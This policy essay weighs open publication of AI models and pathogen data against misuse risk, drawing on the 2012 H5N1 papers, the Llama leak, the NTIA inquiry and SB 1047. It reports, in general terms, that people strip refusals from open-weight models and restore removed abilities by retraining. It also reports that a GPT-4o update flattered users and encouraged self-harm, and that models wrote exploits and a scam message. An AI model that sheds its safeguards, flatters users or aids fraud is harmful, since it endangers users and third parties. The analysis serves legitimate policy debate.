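# Whether Open Information and Open AI Models Can Be Reconciled with the Risks of Powerful AI

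## What openness means in AI, and why it is disputed

Openness in artificial intelligence (AI) is the practice of publishing the parts of an AI system so that people outside the organisation that built it can use, study and change them. It grew out of science, where researchers publish findings for others to check and build on, and out of open-source software, where programmers do the same with code. In both, the usual rule is to publish unless there is a strong reason not to.

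Powerful AI makes it easier to find strong reasons against openness. A model that helps a biologist understand a virus, or a programmer find a flaw in a web browser, may give the same help to someone who wants to spread the virus or exploit the flaw, a problem usually called dual use. A developer who has published such a model cannot take it back. Most people want developers to publish something but not everything, and they disagree about which parts of which models to publish, when, and who should decide.

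### What a developer can publish

A modern AI model is mostly a very large collection of numbers, called weights. When someone types a question, a fairly short program computes an answer from the text and the weights. A training program, not a programmer, sets the weights. It runs the model over an enormous body of text and repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights to improve the model's predictions.

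A developer can decide separately whether to publish a model's weights, its training data (the text, images and other material it learned from), the code for training and running it, and the papers describing the research methods and results. For example, a company may publish a paper but not the weights, or release the weights but disclose almost nothing about the training data.

These are not worth the same to whoever gets them. A paper gives a competitor ideas. Data and code amount to a recipe, but an expensive one to cook: Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Someone who downloads the weights skips that bill, which is why most of the quarrel is about weights. (They still need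 machines. The largest models take a lot of computing power and some expertise to run.)

An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, usually without the training data or code. Most such models are not open source by the standard of the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the definition of open-source software, although people often call them that. The Initiative's Open Source AI Definition requires four freedoms: to use the system for any purpose, to study it, to modify it and to share it. So that people can exercise these freedoms, it also requires access to the weights, the complete code, and information about the data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

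Developers must provide information about the training data, but not always the data itself. If they may not lawfully share some of it, they have to describe it and explain where it came from and how they selected it. This was hard to settle because people from the software world see training data as a model's source code, so leaving any of it out looks like cheating. A contributor to the site All Things Open started with that view but dropped it, reasoning that source code gives explicit instructions and compiles directly into a program, while data influences a model only through patterns. Others still disagree, and their complaint has some merit, because someone who has the weights but not the data can change a model without being able to check what it learned from.

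### From closed to open

Between keeping everything and publishing everything there are several steps.

| What the developer allows | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No outside use | Read about the model, at most | Flamingo (Google, 2022) |
| Use by chosen organisations | Work with the model under set conditions | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) |
| Use by the public, as a service | Send requests to the developer's computers | Anthropic's public Claude models |
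| Download of the weights | Run and alter the model on their own computers | GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) |
| Download of weights, code and data | Also examine how the model came about, and rebuild it | Olmo (Allen Institute for AI) |

A closed model is one that people can use only through services its developer controls, an arrangement called structured access. These services may be available to the public or only to selected users. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a closed model, which means training it further, but keep the resulting weights on their own machines. A developer can also publish a model's weights under a licence that restricts what people may do with them, as Meta has with its Llama models.

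A single model can move through several steps of openness. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that Z.ai, a Chinese developer, first gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners, then opened it more widely as a service, and only then published the weights. Z.ai wrote the paper with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety.

Open-weight models are also relatively up to date. The best of them trailed the best closed models by an average of four months in the first part of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running collection of the research group's measurements. In hacking and related skills, the gap was six to seven months in October.

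### What changes when the weights are public

A company that runs its own model can see what customers ask of it, check who they are, look for patterns of abuse and close accounts. Once people run the model on their own computers, the developer can't see how they use it. This privacy is useful to a hospital that does not want its records to leave the building, but it also helps fraudsters avoid detection.

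Safeguards also become optional. Some, such as filters that block dangerous questions or answers, sit outside the model, and a person who runs the model at home can leave them out. Others are trained into the weights by the developer, so that the model refuses certain requests. People can remove these refusals cheaply. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that there are already thousands of open-weight text models altered to disable their safeguards. People who want to misuse a model do not need the skill to alter it themselves, because one competent team can post an altered version for everyone to download. Even harmless customisation sometimes weakens refusals by accident. Casper and colleagues think that enough further training will undo any safeguard, so developers can realistically aim only for tamper resistance,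 which means making safeguards onerous to remove.

Closed models are also easier to repair after release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI fixed this by restoring the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. A developer can publish a corrected version of such a model but cannot make anyone switch to it.

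The same goes for withdrawing a model altogether. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which puts off casual users, but a determined person will find a copy elsewhere. Opening a model is therefore irreversible, while a developer who keeps one closed can still open it later. This is some reason to wait when the danger is unclear, but not to wait forever, because the research and new firms lost to delay cannot be recovered either. Withholding weights also helps only if they stay private. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, but they doubted that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers.

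### The argument for free flow

The case for publishing is much older than AI. The sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic statement of it for science in *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942). According to Hillmert's *Normative Structure of Social Science* (2021), Merton held that findings belong to the community because they come out of collaboration. The discoverer gets recognition for them but does not own them. New knowledge builds on earlier results, so nobody else can build on a result that its owner keeps secret.

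The programmer Eric Raymond argued for openness in software in *Release Early, Release Often*, an essay on how Linus Torvalds and a crowd of volunteers built the Linux operating system. "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow," Raymond wrote. He reasoned that each user tests a program in a slightly different way and with different tools, so a fault that baffles one person is obvious to another. He accepted Torvalds's correction that the person who finds a problem is usually not the one who understands and fixes it, and that finding it is harder. His evidence was that Linux had not collapsed under its undiscovered bugs. Linux is only one success, though a large one, and Raymond noted that its volunteers were not a random sample, since they cared enough about the program to learn how it worked.

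This carries over to AI models only in part. Outsiders with the weights can find flaws. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, for example, independent researchers could do safety research on a system close to the frontier. But flaws are harder to fix, because some users may not want the fix. People who run an old, flawed web browser have a reason to update because they mostly endanger themselves, whereas someone may keep an old, flawed AI model *because* of the flaw, and the harm falls on other people.

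Arthur Kantrowitz, a Dartmouth professor who had chaired a large research laboratory, argued that secrecy protects the powerful in "The Weapon of Openness" (1989), an essay on Cold War weapons research. He granted that openness gives information to adversaries, but thought a democracy gains more than they do, because technology advances by trial and the elimination of error, and secrecy slows both. Ordinary errors are easy enough to correct, but some are "cherished", meaning that powerful people have staked prestige, money or a political position on them. In open science, critics can attack such an error in journals and meetings, while in a secret project the dispute becomes a contest of political strength. Insiders also gain status from their access to secrets, which helps explain why they see danger in publication.

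Kantrowitz acknowledged the opposite bias in researchers, who are rewarded for publishing and so start out favouring openness. He also made exceptions for wartime, for things like the positions of submarines, and for new organisations in an emergency, which can use secrecy well until people learn to abuse it. His historical evidence, that open societies developed technology fastest, is little more than a correlation. But his point about cherished errors seems to fit an AI company fairly well, because if nobody else can examine a model, the only people able to report that it is unsafe are those with the most to lose from doing so.

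### The argument for restriction

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) introduced terms for describing the opposing worry. He defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition excludes falsehoods, although they also cause harm.

Bostrom classified these hazards partly by the form in which information is transferred. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without such detail. The idea of making a bomb from nuclear fission may be enough to guide a well-prepared developer, and news that somebody has done it strongly suggests that it is worth trying. An attention hazard can arise even when all the facts are already public, because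 there are countless ways of doing harm and a publication that points out the most potent ones saves an adversary from having to search for them. Pointing out that information is already on the internet therefore does not fully answer concerns about publishing it. However, clumsy attempts to hide information also draw attention to it, and banned books often gain readers as a result.

Under this scheme, a paper on a new training method is mostly an idea hazard. Model weights look like a data hazard, though an unusual one, because a running model does some of the work that a blueprint would leave to its reader.

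Bostrom also classified hazards by their effect. An enemy hazard arises when information strengthens a particular opponent. A development hazard arises when progress in a field produces capabilities that lend themselves to accidents or to abuse by many kinds of people, not just a particular opponent. Kantrowitz was responding to the fear of enemy hazards, specifically from the Soviet Union, which had laboratories of its own. His argument is much less useful for assessing the risk from people who could never have built a technology themselves but can now download it.

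Bostrom catalogued these harms without advocating secrecy, and he left open how common they are and how they compare with the benefits of knowledge. He thought the best response to a hazard is often to do nothing, and sometimes to publish more, when the danger comes from people knowing only part of the information. He quoted Kantrowitz on the special interests that secrecy has served. At the end of the paper, he described two policies without choosing between them. Society could decide more deliberately which fields to promote, leave alone or impede, and bring in outsiders to help, since scholars favour their own subjects. Or it could hold to free inquiry without exceptions, on the ground that allowing exceptions weakens the habit of telling the truth.

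### Offence and defence

Neither general argument is enough to decide what a developer should do with a particular model. Both sides accept that publication helps both attackers and defenders, but they disagree about how much it helps each, and this differs from field to field. The offence-defence balance is the relative advantage of attackers or defenders in a given field. How a publication shifts that balance depends on who can act on the information sooner and how much it adds to what attackers and defenders already had. For a model release, the added danger is called marginal risk.

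Disclosing flaws is relatively safe in software because the maker can often write a correction, or patch, within days of a report and send it to every user over the internet. Attackers have a short time to exploit the flaw first, but everyone who installs the patch is then safer than before.

Even here AI has been reducing the time defenders have. A patch shows attackers where the flaw was, but turning that information into an attack used to require scarce experts. Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model 18 recent security patches for the Firefox browser, and the model built 8 working attacks on its own. It built another 8 from 21 patches for the core of Windows, and the slowest of these took under six hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had also turned Firefox fixes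 into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, after the developers had published the fixes but before users had received them. Companies are slow to install patches because their staff have to test them first and many require downtime, so writing a patch in days does not help much if installing it takes weeks.

A dangerous pathogen is a far worse case because there is no equivalent of a software patch for the human body. Scientists have to develop a vaccine or drug, test it on volunteers, manufacture it and get it to billions of people while the disease spreads. The Covid-19 vaccines were the fastest ever developed, and even they took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to the first authorisations in Western countries. Most of the world waited longer. Vaccine makers could start because the genome was published, so the danger of pathogens doesn't mean that biology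 should be secret. But a mistake about what to publish does damage for much longer before a remedy arrives, and the deaths it causes can't be reversed.

The balance can also shift without any change to the model. Tse and colleagues argue that whether a release is acceptable can depend on how good a society's defences are. If every company that makes DNA to order checked its orders for dangerous sequences, a model with a lot of virology knowledge would be safer to publish than it is now.

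## Dangerous biology: the 2012 bird flu papers and today's pathogen data

The H5N1 strain of bird flu has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passes from one person to another. Nobody was sure that it could evolve to spread easily among mammals until two teams showed in 2011 that it could. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each altered the virus until it travelled through the air between ferrets, the animals scientists usually use to study how flu might spread among people. Fouchier sent a paper to *Science* and Kawaoka one to *Nature*.

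The finding gave health officials a reason to treat H5N1 as a possible cause of a pandemic, but the papers also explained how to make such a virus. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, what the journals should print.

### The board changes its mind

In December 2011 the board advised leaving out key details, for fear that somebody would use them to make and release the virus, as CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* recounts. (CIDRAP is an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota.) Selected scientists would still get the complete papers, according to National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance on publishing mutant flu papers?*

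In January 2012 flu researchers from several countries, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, agreed to stop experiments of this kind for 60 days while governments and scientists discussed the risks. The pause lasted until January 2013, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

At a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting in February, the two teams presented unpublished data and cleared up some misunderstandings. They then revised their papers, and the board met again on 29 and 30 March. This time it voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

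NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons for and against publishing. The board started from a strong presumption in favour of publishing and would make an exception only if somebody could directly misuse the information to cause serious harm in the near term, or if the possible harm was so great that no benefit could justify it.

The majority thought neither paper met this test, because the altered viruses did not seem to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They also expected that officials who knew which mutations to look for could watch for them in birds, pigs and people, and choose better vaccine strains. They worried that other countries would see the United States as hiding health information, and would cooperate less.

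The minority thought Fouchier's paper did meet the test. As they read it, the altered viruses spread through the air and seemed about as dangerous as the original strain. Kawaoka had used less virulent strains, so nobody objected to his paper. The minority also doubted the benefits. H5N1 might evolve differently in nature, so watching for the laboratory mutations could distract from the ones that mattered. They thought surveillance was in any case too slow to catch a highly transmissible flu before it spread.

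The two sides disagreed about a fact as well as about how much to value openness. Eighteen experts had access to the manuscripts and the scientists who wrote them, and a third disagreed with the rest about whether one paper was a usable recipe. Nobody is known to have misused either paper since. This is only mild evidence for the majority, since most years would pass without misuse even if the risk were real.

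### Why redaction failed

Publishing the papers without the details required getting the details to the people who needed them and keeping them from everyone else, and neither was possible in practice.

There was no system for sharing the full text. Nobody was responsible for deciding which health officials and researchers qualified, there was no secure way to send them the papers, and legal questions about doing so were unresolved. Both the majority and the minority of the board called for such a system. Without one, redacting the papers would have kept the mutations from the laboratories most likely to find them in the wild.

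It was also late to try to keep the work secret. Editors, reviewers and board members already had drafts. According to the timeline *H5N1*, Fouchier had presented the work at a conference in September 2011, before NIH asked the board to review it. *New Scientist* had written about it that month. By 2012, anyone who followed the dispute knew which two papers to look for.

The concern about other countries had a precedent in 2007, when Indonesia stopped sharing its H5N1 samples with the WHO, complaining that companies used them to make vaccines Indonesians could not afford. If the United States had later withheld what researchers learned from such viruses, countries with outbreaks would have had another reason not to share their samples.

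The Dutch government also held that Fouchier needed a licence to send his paper to an American journal, because European Union rules controlled exports of dual-use technology. Fouchier replied that the rules exempted basic research and at first threatened to publish without a licence, but then applied for one under protest. The government granted it in April 2012. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. A Dutch court ruled in 2013 that the government had been right to demand a licence, but an appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether Fouchier had needed one.

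### From publishing to funding

The board thought that somebody should have considered the risks before the experiments. The US government had begun to move that way the day before the board's reversal, when it announced its first policy requiring agencies to review federally funded work on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins, as CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reported. Further policies followed in 2014, 2017 and 2024.

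The 2024 policy never took effect. On 5 May 2025, a day before it was due to start, President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research", experiments that make a pathogen more harmful. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that the order gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy. The office missed the deadline, which annoyed people who wanted the restrictions. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts as an NIH contractor, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

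The replacement came on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. In it, the United States Government (2026) lists seven outcomes, including making a pathogen more transmissible, changing which species it can infect, helping it evade immunity, and bringing back an extinct one. The policy bars federal funding for any experiment that has a substantial risk of producing one of these outcomes and could do serious harm to society. Borderline proposals go to a single independent review body, which should normally answer within 90 days. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Unlike earlier policies, which relied on lists of pathogens, this one covers all pathogens.

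Wain-Hobson (2026) writes in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's now fall under the ban. Wain-Hobson is a virologist who writes for Biosafety Now, a group that campaigns against such work, but the reading seems right, since both teams set out to change how a virus spreads and among which hosts.

The policy is much milder on publishing. Journals "could consider" stricter review of worrying manuscripts, and authors must describe their precautions if a journal asks. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the health department's official summary, adds that the government does not mean to impede publication. The government now mostly decides which research to fund rather than which results to publish. This avoids the difficulties of redaction, because an experiment that is never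 done leaves nothing to redact, but it also means nobody learns the result. If the rule had applied in 2011, pandemic planners might still be guessing about H5N1.

It is also hard to predict which projects agencies will stop. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter controls, thinks the policy could be either too permissive or too restrictive, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) gives some reason to fear it will be too restrictive. Of 40 projects that the government suspended in 2025, about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. They remain suspended for now. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall told the same outlet's source that the policy was meant to chill all research on infectious disease.

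The suspensions last until agencies have issued detailed guidance and the review body is working. Research institutions have until January 2027 to set up their own review committees. The ban does not cover privately funded research, and extending it to that research would take an act of Congress.

Most work done on computers also falls outside the ban. Scientists may use federal money to build AI models for biology and to design new biological agents with them, as long as no foreign "entity of concern" takes part. The ban applies once somebody proposes to make the agent. For work that stays on computers, the White House will convene a group to monitor AI in biology, as Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported.

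### What a model learns from biological data

Some biological AI models work much like the ones that write text, except that they learn from DNA. Evo 2, an open model of this kind, was trained on about 9 trillion letters of DNA from all the domains of life, according to *The time window before biological AI spreads*. It learned by repeatedly predicting the next letter in a sequence. Natural selection has weeded out most changes that break a gene, which leaves patterns in the sequences that survive. A model that has learned these patterns gives a low probability to a broken gene, so scientists can use it instead of an experiment to estimate whether a mutation does damage. They can also use it to write new sequences.

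DNA sequences are plentiful, but scientists cannot tell from the sequences alone what each change does to an organism. For that, they need functional data, which come from experiments such as altering a virus in many ways and measuring how well each version attaches to a human cell or escapes an antibody. These data are scarce because producing them takes laboratory work. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (2025) names the shortage as one of the barriers to more capable models. Removing that barrier would help vaccine designers, but it would also help anyone trying to design a more dangerous virus.

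Evo 2's developers wanted to publish its weights without giving everybody a tool for designing dangerous viruses. They therefore left out of the training data all viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi, and kept those that infect bacteria. Jassi Pannu, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins who worked on this, said in *Bioinfohazards*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that the model's performance on the missing viruses was effectively random. ESM3, a model of proteins, provides a cleaner test because its developers trained one version with the viral data and one without. The version without it did noticeably worse on viral tasks. The drawback is that a model trained without data on human viruses cannot help the people who fight them.

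Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) report in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* that excluding pathogen data from training is only partly effective once a model's weights are public, because further training on that kind of data restores some of the lost ability.

A developer who leaves data out of a model's training is relying on nobody else adding them back. (Developers of language models filter their training text for similar reasons.) At present anyone can download the data anonymously, so the obvious next step is to control access to them.

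### Biosecurity Data Levels

Bloomfield (a law professor at Fordham), Pannu and others proposed how to do this in two papers. The shorter, *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), appeared in *Science*. Their proposal sorts data about pathogens into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what an AI model could learn from them. The levels are named after laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales do not correspond.

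| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Who gets access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below | Anyone |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes | Registered users, whose downloads the host logs and limits |
| 2 | Traits such as host range in viruses that could cause pandemics among animals | Users with a verified identity |
| 3 | Transmissibility, virulence and resistance to immunity or medicines in viruses likely to infect people | Users with approval for a particular purpose |
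| 4 | What makes a potential pandemic virus worse than its natural form | Users who have passed screening in advance |

At levels 3 and 4, researchers would work in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system that holds the data. They would submit a program to run there, and a reviewer would check the results before they are released. England's OpenSAFELY already works this way with patient records. If researchers trained a model on the most hazardous data, its weights would also have to stay inside the environment.

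The rules would cover only new data. A scientist planning an experiment would first work out its level, ideally with a simple online tool, and a committee would check the answer by a fixed deadline. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules and handle the most worrying cases, and scientists could appeal to a separate body. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to apply all this to private laboratories too. If Congress is slow, they want NIH to start with the scientists it funds.

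Pannu guessed that about 99% of biological data would stay open, and thought that the top two levels might affect a few dozen laboratories at most. Nobody keeps track of such data, so this is only a guess. Level 1 is also broader than the 99% figure suggests. It covers new genomes of any virus that infects, for example, a chicken or a tomato plant, so many ordinary scientists would have to use the system, though only to log in. Flu researchers are used to this because GISAID, the main database for flu genomes, has long required users to register and accept its terms.

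The proposal has less formal support than some reports suggested. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) said that more than 100 researchers had endorsed it, but they had endorsed an earlier, more general appeal for some system of data controls. That appeal was written after a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. The *Science* paper containing the proposal has twelve authors, four of whom had joined the appeal.

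Others would restrict the tools. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, sorts AI tools by risk and sets out how to check that a user is legitimate. Pannu thinks controls on models are hard to introduce because academic biologists depend on sharing and altering each other's open models. The data levels are partly meant to protect this practice. A developer can publish a model like Evo 2 with less worry if outsiders cannot get the data needed to restore an ability it lacks.

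There is also a commercial case for managed access. In *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, Judd (2026) proposes it for American biological data in general, which sit in separate collections that do not work well together. A shared secure platform could make the data easier to use, at least for people with access.

### Objections

The most concrete criticism concerns vaccines. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, applies the levels to early 2020. Scientists shared the virus's genome on 10 January. Within weeks, and before the WHO declared a pandemic in March, laboratories around the world were measuring how the virus's spike protein attaches to human cells, and Moderna and BioNTech were choosing vaccine candidates. Much of that experimental data would probably have been classified as level 3 or 4.

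Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for a pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. But in January 2020 no committee could have known how significant the COVID-19 outbreak was, and even a short delay in releasing the data would have mattered. Opening the data immediately by default, and letting officials restrict them later, would solve much of this problem.

An exception for the virus causing an outbreak would not fully solve the problem, because it does not obviously cover older data on related viruses. Covid vaccine designers knew to target the spike protein because of years of research on the first SARS virus, as Pannu pointed out in the podcast. Without a broader exception, scientists would still have needed approval to get the data from that research when they urgently needed it. They could presumably have read the published conclusions, so the restriction would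 have slowed their work without hiding the findings.

Bloomfield and colleagues report that the existing NIH committees that control access to human genetic data can take months to decide, and that scientists find some of their decisions arbitrary and nearly impossible to appeal. The proposal therefore includes deadlines and an appeals body, though it is unclear whether a busy agency with a small budget could meet the deadlines and keep the appeals body running.

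Poorer countries have more to lose from limits on pathogen data. *Responsible AI in biotechnology*, a review, reports experts' warnings that such limits could damage global collaboration, and cites the WHO's view that sharing genomes is vital for detecting and responding to epidemics. Secure environments with enough computing power to train AI models are expensive. Bloomfield and colleagues ask Congress to pay for a platform that small laboratories can use, but that alone would not help a laboratory in Jakarta. If a country sends in virus samples and its scientists then have to ask an American committee for the results, it could easily make the same complaint Indonesia made in 2007. Any international version of the platform would need to guarantee these scientists access from the start.

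The controls might also be ineffective. According to the same review, methods for designing proteins and viruses often rely on unrelated or widely available data. The proposal assumes that functional data matter most, but some models already use sequences alone to predict how well viral variants will do. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that they would have to redraw the levels if models learned to generalise well enough from sequences.

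NIH could enforce the levels by making them a condition of its grants, but that would not cover private companies, whose work is the hardest to see, or foreign laboratories without American money. The gap may be tolerable at first because, according to Scaling Laws' *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity* (2026), most of the high-level data come from the United States. It would grow as laboratories in other countries did more of this work, and any one of them could make a dataset available to everyone.

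### Would it have worked in 2012?

The data levels would have solved the timing problem, because Fouchier and Kawaoka would have had to classify their data before collecting any, and so before they could circulate drafts or present results at a conference.

The data levels would also have avoided the argument that split the board. The 12 members willing to publish and the 6 opposed disagreed about whether the altered viruses were both transmissible and highly lethal. Level 4 covers enhanced transmissibility *or* enhanced virulence, so both sides would have placed the data in that level. This rule is easier to apply but also stricter, since it would have restricted data that the majority was willing to publish.

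There would also have been a place to keep the details and a procedure for deciding who could see them, as the board had asked. Grant conditions would have applied even to the work in Rotterdam, because NIH had funded both studies (Collins, 2012, *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*).

The sensitive part of the 2012 papers was short, which would make it hard for a secure environment to protect. Such an environment is good at protecting a dataset of a million measurements, which nobody can memorize and which is valuable to an AI model because of its size, but a visiting scientist can remember a few facts. Although reviewers could stop those facts from leaving in a file, a health official who wants to look for dangerous mutations in poultry has to tell the people searching what the mutations are. In a case like H5N1, approved users would have had to keep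 a secret shared among laboratories in many countries, and the proposal has no better way of making them do so than the board had in 2012.

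## Meta's Llama and the 2024 US inquiry into open weights

In 2012 the bird flu board wanted to give sensitive details only to approved scientists. Meta, the owner of Facebook, tried a similar restriction on the weights of its first Llama language model in February 2023, but it lasted about a week.

### From leak to open release

Researchers, officials and members of civil society could apply to Meta for a copy of LLaMA's weights. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reported that on 3 March somebody posted a link on 4chan, an anonymous message board, through which anyone could download them. The link used BitTorrent, which passes files directly between users' computers, so there was no central copy to delete, though Meta still sent takedown requests. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called it the first leak of a major technology company's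 proprietary AI model. Every approved applicant had received a complete copy, so a single careless or unhappy recipient could make the weights available to everyone.

US Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in June 2023. They accepted that researchers who have the full model can run tests that a closed service does not allow, and that leaving AI to a few companies could stifle competition. But they thought Meta should have expected the model to leak, and complained that its paper on Llama hardly considered misuse. ChatGPT refused to write a note posing as a message from someone's son in need of money, but Llama wrote it. The senators asked whether Meta had considered letting researchers use the model through an online service, or in a "sandbox" on Meta's own computers.

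Meta instead became more open. Six weeks after the letter, it published Llama 2 for anyone to download, under a licence that let most businesses use it for free. Llama 3 followed in April 2024, and a much larger version, Llama 3.1 405B, in July. Zuckerberg explained that Meta did not make its money by selling access to models and did not want to depend on a competitor's closed system the way it already depended on Apple's phones.

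Llama's licences forbid some uses, including military ones, but Meta has little power to enforce them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions allegations that people used Llama models for Chinese military purposes. Criminals may also have used Llama 2 to help steal employees' login details. There are few confirmed cases of serious harm from these early models, which is somewhat reassuring, but nobody can watch what people do with weights they have downloaded.

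### The NTIA's inquiry

In an October 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden directed the Commerce Department to ask the public about open weights. One of its agencies, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), received 332 comments and published its findings on 30 July 2024, a week after Meta released Llama 3.1.

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) considered three policies: restricting the publication of weights, monitoring the risks, and accepting or promoting openness. The agency chose monitoring. It found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be.

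The NTIA counted only marginal risks, meaning those that were greater with published weights than with both closed models and other technologies, such as search engines. To justify restricting a future model, the risk also had to exceed that from models already published. On the most serious threat, the NTIA judged that no model of the time, open or closed, gave people more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than they could get from the internet.

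The NTIA also thought restrictions would slow safety research and outside scrutiny, and might drive talent and investment abroad. They would achieve little if other countries kept publishing weights. Some commenters argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights as speech. A rule based on model size would also miss existing harms, because people were already using models far below the NTIA's cut-off of ten billion weights to make sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults.

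The NTIA wanted the government to collect evidence, evaluate it, and act on it if necessary. For each risk, officials would choose warning signs, set a threshold for each, and prepare policies to consider once a model crossed it. They would also measure what the agency called the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open-weight model matching it. By testing closed models, officials could learn what open-weight models would later be able to do and use the runway to prepare. If the danger was great enough, they could restrict access to the weights.

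The NTIA admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of these risks. It also recognised that evidence for restricting a model might emerge only after the model had been published, when a restriction would no longer do much good. Testing closed models first is a reasonable solution, but only if the government can act before open-weight developers catch up.

### SB 1047

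California's legislature was less willing to wait. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill covering models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and $100 million to train. Llama 3.1 405B used less than half that much computation, so the bill mostly concerned models that nobody had yet published.

Developers of such models would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors, and be able to shut the model down. They would also have had to take reasonable care that it did not cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass deaths or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage. The state's attorney general could have sued violators.

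People who worked on open models objected that a developer cannot shut down copies on other people's computers. Wiener accepted this and limited the requirement to copies under the developer's control. Their concerns about altered models were harder to satisfy. The final bill shifted responsibility to anyone who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning a model, but left the original developer responsible for cheaper alterations, including removing a model's refusals, which costs very little. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in *Fortune* that developers would respond by withholding models, which would hurt universities because they rely on open ones. Meta also opposed the bill, while Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, supported it.

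The objection about altered models was right about the bill's likely effect. If people can remove any safeguard, a developer who publishes weights can show reasonable care mainly by showing that the model could not cause a critical harm even without its safeguards. The bill would therefore have allowed developers to publish models that met this test, and would probably have amounted to a ban on publishing the rest. Whether that was a fault depends on whether anyone should publish models that can help cause mass deaths, and few of the bill's opponents argued that they should. Most thought that such models were far off, or that the bill's vague wording would frighten developers of harmless ones.

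The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. His main objection was to the bill's scope rather than its effect on open source. He said that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed a narrower bill by Wiener, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents but still lets them release the weights of any model.

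### How to measure marginal risk

Most commenters to the NTIA agreed that marginal risk was the right thing to measure, and in January 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus on this. There was no such consensus on how to measure it. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) had proposed a six-step method adapted from threat analysis in computer security. They tried it on two kinds of misuse and got opposite results.

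| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Making sexual images of real people without consent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Hackers, from individuals to state-backed groups, look for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups alter pictures of people they know or of public figures |
| 2. Describe the existing risk without open models | Attackers already have free automated tools, and need only one flaw | People used Photoshop and face-swapping programs; users of one Telegram bot made over 100,000 images |
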